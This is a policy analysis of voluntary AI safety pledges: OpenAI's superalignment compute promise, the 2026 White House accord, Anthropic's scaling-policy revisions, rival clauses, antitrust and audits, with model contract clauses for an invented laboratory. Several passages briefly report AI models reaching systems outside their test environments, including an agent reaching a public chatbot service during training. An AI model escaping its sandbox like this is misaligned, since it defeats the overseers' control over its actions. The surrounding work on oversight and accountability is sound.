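By May 2024 Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. It received a share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned. Another said the problem had existed from the start. The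 sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

This is good evidence that the team was short of resources. It does not quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because less than eleven months of the four years had passed. On the back-loaded reading, OpenAI was still on course, and even on the 5% reading, nobody outside the company could tell whether it was. Although disbanding the team makes those readings look like excuses, the wording of the pledge permits them.

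OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work", and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theory about future ones. On 1 August 2024 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. He presented this as what OpenAI had said in July 2023, but the promise had changed. The 20% was no longer a share of only the computing resources OpenAI had by July 2023, which could make the pledge much bigger, but work on the safety of current products now seemed to count towards it. Altman's post did not give the company's total computing resources, so outsiders could not use it to check either version.

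OpenAI could have written the original promise as four benchmarks. Let C be the number of chip-hours that the compute secured on 5 July 2023 could supply in one year. The table uses the less demanding of the two steady readings, 5% a year. The last column again assumes 100,000 chips running around the clock.

| Year ending | Minimum for the year | Minimum running total | Running total with 100,000 chips |
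|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July 2024 | 5% of C | 5% of C | 43.8 million chip-hours |
| 4 July 2025 | 5% of C | 10% of C | 87.6 million chip-hours |
| 4 July 2026 | 5% of C | 15% of C | 131.4 million chip-hours |
| 4 July 2027 | 5% of C | 20% of C | 175.2 million chip-hours |

OpenAI would publish C at the outset and, by the end of each July, the number of hours used. Someone outside the research leadership would count the hours from usage logs. Only superalignment research would qualify, whichever team did it. OpenAI would have until the end of September to make up any shortfall, in addition to the hours due for the following year, and any hours still missing after that would be a breach.

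With dated benchmarks, the public would have known by the autumn of 2024 whether OpenAI had kept the first year's promise. The benchmarks might also have helped the team get compute inside the company. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue for its compute, so his departure left it without an advocate. A published minimum partly makes up for that loss, because a manager who refuses a request in May knows that the company may have to report a miss in July.

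### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

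The accord has four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
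3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

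The document's wording is softer than some of the press coverage suggests. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* uses the word "mandates", but according to Infosecurity Magazine, the text says companies "should" establish the four layers. In the nearly complete Bulgarian translation in *Кой ще ни пази от полудял ИИ?*, the list follows the words "we believe", so it reads as an opinion about how every company in the industry ought to behave. The signatories make their own promise only in the closing sentence, which Republic World quotes: "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

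The September text contained no dates or penalties. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". In October he set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, but Crowell & Moring describe its job as coordinating federal policy and writing a report within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

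The accord also lacks several of the decisions that make a benchmark checkable. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the companies have no common auditor and no single method of testing. They have no baseline either, so a company that was already taking all four steps could sign the accord and change nothing. WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

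Some dates were set on 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. Reuters reported most of the milestones from the White House statement. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes the milestone on technical controls most fully, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The grades below reflect only whether an outsider could tell that a company had missed the date.

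| Milestone | Date | Could an outsider tell? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Hardly. Many developers already have safety teams and could rename one | Poor |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Only if the company or the auditor makes it public | Fair |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | Yes, though the roadmap itself could be thin | Good |
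| Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | No. The standards are internal, and the quoted statement sets no minimum | Poor |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | No. The meeting is private, and the companies only "will aim to" hold it | Very poor |

The milestone with the highest grade is a deadline for announcing further deadlines. The order is also odd, because the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. All the dates were still in the future when Sputnik reported the statement on 4 December.

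A company may name its auditor on time and still receive little scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Any of them would satisfy the December wording. The duty to form an internal team is equally vague. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists choices that the White House statement leaves open, including whether the team examines only the models or also the company's security and governance, and whether its members are employees or outside specialists. The companies could remove much of this ambiguity by publishing the auditor's name, the level of assurance and the date of the first report.

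### Changing the measure without moving the date

Companies have a good reason to avoid fixed measures, because the science changes. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its research priorities would "evolve substantially", and a list of eligible projects from that July might well have excluded valuable work by 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that limits on AI should evolve as safety techniques improve, and that interpreting shared standards will always take some judgment. Most developers seem to agree, since METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out only xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical scores from capability tests.

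Fixed measures also invite gaming. If a laboratory has to use a certain number of chip-hours by 31 December, the quickest way to get there late in the year is to run a few enormous experiments that nobody needs. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

These reasons justify letting the measure change, but not leaving out the date, the person who measures or the duty to publish. A company can fix these for five years and still update what it counts, so long as it announces the change before the year begins, explains it, and reports the old measure beside the new one for a while. Most of the frameworks that METR compared already have a set procedure for periodic updates. OpenAI has begun to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which the company calls its closest approximation of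 a model's IQ. If it later prefers another score, publishing both for a time would let outsiders compare them.

Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to announce in May 2024 whether testing models under development now counted towards the 20%, and from what date. This would have applied even if Altman and Brockman were right that such testing was more useful than theory.

Gaming is harder to deal with, because a pointless experiment uses as many chip-hours as a good one. A benchmark for results would be harder to game, but a company cannot promise a discovery. OpenAI did aim to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years and convince other researchers that it had, but it admitted in the same announcement that it might not succeed. A more realistic option is to keep the benchmark for compute and publish a list of projects with the compute each one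 used, so that other researchers could at least see any padding.

### A benchmark clause for the laboratory

The invented laboratory could add this to its agreement with the university centre:

> For each calendar year from 2027 to 2031, the Laboratory will use compute costing at least 10% of that year's research-compute budget, and no less than $200 million, on the project types listed in Schedule A. By 31 January of the next year, it will publish the amount used, the total budget, a list of the projects and the same figures for 2026, after an outside accountant has checked them against its usage records. It will make up any shortfall by 31 March, in addition to meeting the new year's commitment. Any shortfall remaining on that date is a breach, which later spending does not cancel. The Laboratory may change Schedule A or the counting method only by public notice before a year begins, and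 will report that year's figures under both the old and new terms.

With a minimum of $200 million, the laboratory gains nothing by relabelling research as product development. It already has to hand missing compute to the centre by 31 March, and that transfer would count as making up the shortfall. The laboratory could now be in breach as early as 31 March 2028, whereas under a single five-year total it could not be in breach before the end of 2031. Each missed year is also a separate breach with its own date, so the centre would find it easier than Musk did to tell when its time to sue began to run.

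The laboratory's finance department might accept all of this and ask only to change the yearly amounts. The total stays at $1 billion in both versions below.

| Year | Steady version | Running total | Back-loaded version | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $200 million | $200 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| 2028 | $200 million | $400 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| 2029 | $200 million | $600 million | $120 million | $200 million |
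| 2030 | $200 million | $800 million | $300 million | $500 million |
| 2031 | $200 million | $1 billion | $500 million | $1 billion |

The back-loaded version has as many dates and is as easy to check, but it is much weaker. The laboratory could meet its first two benchmarks by spending a fifth of what the steady schedule requires, which would show only that it keeps promises when they cost little. If it walked away at the end of 2029, it would have done $200 million of safety research instead of $600 million. It would also have more reason to walk away, because it would save $800 million instead of $400 million.

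The incentive condition gives the same result when applied to the last year alone. With a 90% chance of detection, the penalty and loss of trust needed to protect the 2031 payment total about $222 million in the steady version and about $556 million in the back-loaded one. Research done in 2031 also comes too late for any model released in 2028.

A laboratory may have legitimate reasons to start slowly. A new team may be unable to use $200 million of compute well in its first year, and chips improve, so a dollar buys more computation later. A yearly minimum allows for this. With a minimum of $100 million, the laboratory might spend $100 million, $160 million, $200 million, $260 million and $280 million. It would then have done $460 million of research by the end of 2029, and abandoning the pledge at that point would save it $540 million.

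## Clauses that let a company revise or leave its pledge

The benchmark clause has a gap because it lets the laboratory change Schedule A, the list of project types that count as safety research, just by announcing the change before a year begins. On 31 December 2028, the laboratory could add routine testing of its commercial products and meet most of its 2029 target with work it would have done anyway. It would still have to report its 2029 figures under the old terms, so outsiders would notice the drop, but the laboratory would not be in breach.

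Most AI companies have left themselves much more freedom than this to revise or leave a pledge. They can amend it, treat it as expired, cite a rival's conduct as a reason to depart from it, or remove it from their website.

### Four ways out

Clauses that let a company amend its pledge are the most open. The Seoul commitments require only public reasons for a change, but version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out a fuller procedure. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic publishes the new text with a list of the differences, but it may do so on the day the change takes effect.

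It is less clear when the White House promises of 2023 expire, because nobody specified which regulations would end them. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, took effect in January 2026. A company could argue that either law ended its promises, or that only an act of Congress can. The White House did not name anyone to settle the question. It would have been better for each promise to end separately, once a law required the same thing. SB 53 might then have replaced the promise to publish reports without ending the promise to research societal risks.

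A company can also remove a pledge without comment. In early March 2025, The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its transparency page. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them and would add a section to prevent confusion. That may well be true, but outsiders learned of the change only because a watchdog was comparing old and new copies of the page.

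| Way out | Who decides | Notice | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment (Anthropic's policy) | The board, on the chief executive's proposal | None required | The new text and a list of changes |
| Expiry (White House, 2023) | Nobody named, so in practice each company | None | Possibly nothing |
| Rival exception (OpenAI's framework) | The company | None required in advance | An acknowledgement that safeguards have changed |
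| Silent removal | The company | None | A missing page, if someone kept a copy |

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

In September 2023, in the first version of its policy, Anthropic sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the level it was about to reach. In version 2.0, a year later, it changed much of the testing but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

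Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It publishes its plans in a safety roadmap whose goals are "not hard commitments". It also took on some new duties, including reporting on its models' risks every three to six months.

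Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause is in an appendix on competitors. It applies to a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

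Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is close behind, because Anthropic would not have a clear lead and could not say that all its competitors were safe. Several companies are usually within a few months of each other, so this is probably the most likely situation in which anyone would want Anthropic to pause.

Anthropic's main reason was that the risk to the world depends on every developer. If careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describes a second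 reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026). Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could bring huge costs or even a pause.

The second reason is more persuasive because it holds whatever the rivals do. The first describes a real problem, but Anthropic gave up the promise while conceding that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

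The old text allowed this, because Anthropic had always been able to amend the policy with its board's approval. From the start, in 2023, it also envisaged loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly. Version 2 widened this exception to cover any frontier developer that passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Even then, Anthropic expected to lower its own safeguards only because doing so would add little to the risk. No such event had occurred by February 2026, so Anthropic had to rely on its general power to amend.

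Critics replied that the company had encouraged people to believe something stronger. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had earlier dismissed a sceptic in a public exchange, insisting that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger later said in his defence that he had described the conditions but had not promised that they would never change. A commenter on LessWrong objected that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have written that down.

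Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He conceded that it was easy to get the impression of a binding commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for that.

Anthropic followed the wording of its policy but broke the promise that many people reasonably thought it had made. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, but he also wanted the company held to account.

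By 8 July 2026 Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of the policy, its fourth revision in less than five months. Frequent revision isn't a bad sign in itself. Anthropic made the first of these changes in April because readers had pointed out two unclear passages. Outsiders can only tell a clarification from a weakened commitment by comparing the texts, which is much easier when the company publishes a list of changes.

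### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

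OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's present position because it applies only after a triggering event. It also sets a minimum standard for safeguards, which Anthropic's version 2 lacked, although Anthropic had promised in return to press the American government for regulation. That minimum is not very firm. Suppose OpenAI's normal safeguards stop 99 of every 100 dangerous requests and a rival releases a model that stops 50. OpenAI could satisfy the clause's last condition by stopping 60, and only its own judgement about overall risk would keep the figure higher. If several companies adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would influence the standard for all of them.

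### Why matched restraint can hold

Both companies' clauses deal with rivalry by loosening the promise. A conditional commitment, which binds a company only if others make or keep the same promise, can instead use rivalry to support the promise.

Suppose the invented laboratory has one rival, and each decides every year whether to spend $200 million on safety research. Every $200 million spent is worth $150 million to each company, because both can use the results and an accident at either would frighten customers away from both. The table shows each company's yearly gain in millions of dollars, with the laboratory's first.

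| | Rival spends | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory spends** | 100, 100 | −50, 150 |
| **Laboratory skips** | 150, −50 | 0, 0 |

If both laboratories spend, each puts in $200 million and gets $300 million of benefit, for a net gain of $100 million. If only one spends, it loses $50 million and its rival gains $150 million. Each laboratory is therefore $50 million better off not spending, whatever the other does, so neither spends and neither gets the $100 million.

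Suppose each company promises to spend for as long as the other does. If both keep their word from 2027 to 2031, each gains $500 million. A company that cheats from the start gains $150 million a year until the other notices and stops too. If detection takes one year, the cheater gains $150 million, and if it takes three, $450 million, both less than it would gain by keeping its word. If detection takes four years, the cheater gains $600 million, and the arrangement fails. The laboratory's benchmark clause requires a checked report by 31 January, so a rival that cheated under the same clause would be exposed after about thirteen months.

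The arrangement is weak in its last year. A company that spends until 2030 and skips 2031 gets $550 million, because the other has no later year in which to respond. If both expect this, 2030 starts to look like the last year that matters, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier year. To prevent this, the companies could renew the arrangement before it runs out, or rely on a separate penalty such as the compute the laboratory owes the university centre.

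Stopping altogether is also a clumsy response, since one company's lapse would end both safety programmes. A partial cut could be enough to deter the rival, which gains only $50 million a year by skipping. If the laboratory cuts its own spending by 40%, the rival loses $60 million of benefit, and $120 million of research stays in place. This works only if the rival expects a prompt response.

Promises to pause training are harder to match than promises to spend. A company that cheats on spending for a year saves some money, but one that secretly trains for a few months may gain a lead that its rival never closes, especially if the new model helps to build the next one. By then the rival's threat to resume training does little to deter cheating. Companies would need to know within weeks whether their rivals had stopped, which is one argument for embedded evaluators.

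### Waiting until enough companies have signed

A conditional promise still leaves open who goes first. Economists address this with the assurance contract, which binds nobody until enough people have joined. Crowdfunding sites often work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose five laboratories can each spend $200 million on safety research, and each one's research is worth $60 million to every laboratory. If three take part, each receives $180 million in benefits and so loses $20 million, but if four do, each gains $40 million. The laboratories could therefore agree that their pledges begin when the fourth one signs, which would let a laboratory sign early without risking having to fund research alone.

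The fifth laboratory would then receive $240 million of benefit without paying anything, compared with a net $100 million if it joined, so each company would prefer to be the one outside. Setting the threshold at five removes this temptation, but it gives the most reluctant company a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only once at least 55 countries had joined, including industrialised ones responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, which took more than seven years. An AI version might count shares of computing power, so that the agreement could start without a small company but not without the largest ones. The economist Alexander Tabarrok has suggested paying a bonus to those who signed if the total falls short, which gives people a reason to sign even when they expect failure. A foundation could fund such a bonus for AI companies.

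### The antitrust problem

A conditional pledge needs at least two companies, and an agreement between competitors to do less can raise antitrust problems in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) explains that courts condemn some agreements automatically, including bare agreements to restrict output. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. A pact to slow development could fall into the first group, in which case a safety argument probably wouldn't save it.

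In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this safety defence, refusing to accept that competition itself could be the problem.

Holland & Knight think a court would treat companies quite differently if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own timetable, rather than agreeing on one. The laboratory's pledge to spend 10% of its compute therefore carries less antitrust risk than a promise to delay a model. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research, including through a rule-of-reason test, but it was not written for agreements to slow development.

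Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies worry that it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused the companies of trying to form a cartel, in remarks quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He has a point, because an agreement to slow down would benefit the companies already ahead whether or not it made anyone safer. A waiver limited to published safety standards, with a government official present at meetings and an end date, would meet part of this objection, but it would not help a newcomer that could not afford to comply.

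### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) notes that this step binds the company making the promise, while the others would also bind its competitors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, but no companies made matching commitments on the pace of development. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow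 Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Later that month, OpenAI still paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In one of the incidents before the pause, an agent had reached a public chatbot service during a training task. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged a competitive disadvantage and acted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

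The pause is evidence that unilateral restraint is possible, though the payoff table might seem to rule it out. But OpenAI had strong reasons to pause, since another escape could have hurt the company itself. In the table, a benefit of more than $200 million to the spender alone would make spending worthwhile whatever the rival did. The pause is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would stop when most of the danger fell on other people. OpenAI also chose when to begin the pause and could choose when to end it, so outsiders had no promise to hold it to.

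On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to limits they would not cross until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a defined milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of text prediction that OpenAI has begun to publish. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. Pachocki associated scores below 0.8 with powerful abilities in hacking and mathematics, and expected further new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68. He did not propose where the first limit should be or when it should start.

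A common limit needs a standard measure, and perplexity isn't one yet. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki himself listed several of its faults. Laboratories test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity, so a company could respect the limit and still build a much more dangerous model. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's scores also come from internal code that outsiders cannot check. Pachocki hoped that more openness would produce better ways to compare models, and he wanted other measurements used alongside perplexity.

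Altman and Greg Brockman made the idea a company proposal on 30 November. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A News reports that they also called on other companies to join them in preferring never to build superintelligence over building it in a way that gives up human control. Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. The amendment problem would also recur across the whole industry, since someone would have to decide when safety techniques had improved enough to loosen the limits.

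Amodei published his sequel the same day. Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would extend this delay of at least six weeks if safety work was not far enough along. The Associated Press quotes him calling the delay "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, WPXI).

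Anthropic would also test a 14-day waiting period after training, during which it would not use a new frontier model for research on making the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer and to let a regulator extend the period, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic would test alone. The difference may be partly because the 14 days are a first trial, but we would also expect it from the payoff table.

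A law would remove the need for assurance contracts and antitrust waivers, because no company could opt out. Until one passes, Amodei is offering his own judgement of when to stop. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognise that point and act on it. Anthropic could answer him by naming in advance the findings that would make it stop.

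### An amendment clause for the laboratory

A company needs some way to correct a mistake, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a promise nobody can adjust will end in a sudden retreat. The laboratory could keep that freedom and still give up easy exit by replacing its right to change Schedule A on notice alone:

> The Laboratory may strengthen this pledge at any time. A change weakens the pledge if it lowers the amount due, postpones a date, or counts work that did not count before. The Laboratory may weaken the pledge only with the Centre's written consent, and only after publishing the old and new texts and its reasons. The change takes effect on the first 1 January that falls at least 180 days after publication. If a law requires part of this research, the pledge ends for that part only. If a rival that has published a matching pledge reports a shortfall of more than 25%, the Laboratory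 may reduce its own commitment for the following year to no less than $120 million.

Adding product testing to Schedule A on 31 December would now count as a weakening. If the laboratory published notice at the end of 2028 and the centre agreed, the change would take effect a year later, on 1 January 2030. The delay also reduces what the laboratory can save by leaving. If it announces in January 2029 that it wants to end the pledge, and the centre consents, it still owes $200 million for that year and saves $400 million instead of $600 million. If it waits until August 2029, it also owes the payment for 2030.

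The rule on rivals uses the 40% cut from the earlier example. It depends on a published report, so the laboratory can't use a rumour about a competitor as an excuse. A rival that never made a matching pledge doesn't count, because the laboratory knew about that risk when it signed. Lawyers should check the wording, since a pledge that names a competitor could look like an agreement with that competitor.

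A 180-day delay would have kept Anthropic's old promise to pause in force until late August 2026, giving employees, customers and officials time to argue about the replacement before it applied. Anthropic would also have spent those months under a policy it considered unwise, with the same incentive as before not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Stricter amendment rules strengthen that incentive, because the company can no longer avoid a pause by rewriting the policy. These rules therefore work only if someone else can examine the evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

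The centre is not an ideal judge either, because it receives free compute when the laboratory falls short of its pledge and might refuse a sensible change to get that compute. It might also depend on the laboratory too much to refuse a bad change. The parties could let either side take a disputed change to an arbitrator, who would have 60 days to decide whether the published reasons justify it. The old terms would apply until the arbitrator decides.

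## Reporting and outside checks

An arbitrator judging the laboratory's reasons for changing its pledge needs evidence that doesn't come only from the laboratory, and so does anyone who wants to know whether the safety research took place. In the incentive condition, checking raises p, the chance that someone detects a breach. For that to happen, the laboratory has to record what it used its chips for, someone has to examine the records and recognise a shortfall, and the finding has to reach people who can act on it.

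A breach stays hidden if any of these three steps fails, so p, the probability that it comes to light, is the product of the steps' chances of working. For p to reach 0.8, three equally reliable steps would each have to work about 93% of the time, since 0.93³ is about 0.8. If the company can suppress half of the unwelcome findings, p cannot rise above 0.5, however careful the auditor is.

A confidential audit is enough to make the penalty, S, credible, because the university centre can claim the missing compute after reading a private report. But customers, employees and ministers can withdraw their trust, R, only if they hear about the breach.

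### What public documents reveal

The easiest check is to read what companies publish about themselves. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this for the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They covered the fifteen companies that signed that year and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

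The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined in September. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. Some of the later signatories build few large models and have little to report about guarding them.

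Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that doesn't match the individual companies' scores.) They scored highest on marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, but half the companies made no models that generate either and mostly got their points automatically.

These scores measure disclosure. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Secrecy is reasonable for some security measures, since a detailed description could help a thief. Eight companies also scored zero on rewards for people who report flaws, where secrecy is harder to defend because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports.

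A high score can also mislead. OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research, even though its Superalignment team reportedly had not received all the compute it was promised. A company can publish good safety research while breaking a promise about how much of it to do. A yes-or-no indicator based on public papers would give our invented laboratory the same point whether it spent $200 million or $20 million.

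Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet each part and what they would have done anyway. Outsiders could then at least tell whether a company had done nothing or had acted without disclosing it.

Later assessments have gone beyond public documents. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared how much access seven companies gave safety researchers to their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu had published the weights of their best models, Google and xAI had done so only for weaker ones, and OpenAI offered a public tool for further training. Anthropic had given employee-level access to one outsider, Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research. The institute also sent questionnaires. OpenAI replied that the American and British AI safety institutes and three private groups had tested its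 o3 model before release. A questionnaire can uncover unpublished work, but assessors must rely on the company's word.

METR had better evidence for its May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review unpublished material on how well the companies control their own AI agents. The companies could decide which of this material became public, but METR gave them no editorial control over its conclusions. None of these later assessments repeats the 30 indicators, so they can't show whether the companies have kept their 2023 promises any better since 2024.

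### Who appoints and pays the checker

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and fellow economists arranged for some factories to get a randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund. Other inspectors might repeat that auditor's readings to check them. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The independent auditors reported more honestly, and their factories then cut their pollution.

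Anthropic's choice of its first embedded evaluator shows the difficulty of keeping outside checks independent. It named the consulting firm Accenture and will pay for the work itself, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it. Accenture may well do honest work, but a harsh report could cost it far more than the evaluation fee.

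METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It still depends on the companies for access, and a company that dislikes a report can refuse to let METR evaluate its models again.

So far that hasn't happened at Anthropic. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from AI that automates AI research, and judged that the account did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about the overall risk. METR's *Updates* lists two more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that autumn, so the criticism did not end the relationship. But Anthropic is only one company, and it wants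 a reputation for openness.

### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator who works inside the company can look for things the company did not think to hand over or preferred not to. That was the appeal of the promises Dario Amodei and Sam Altman made in September 2026. Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to an employee's, so that they could watch training and talk to staff, and Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

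Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the principles is that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. It makes less sense for a broken spending pledge, which nobody can exploit.

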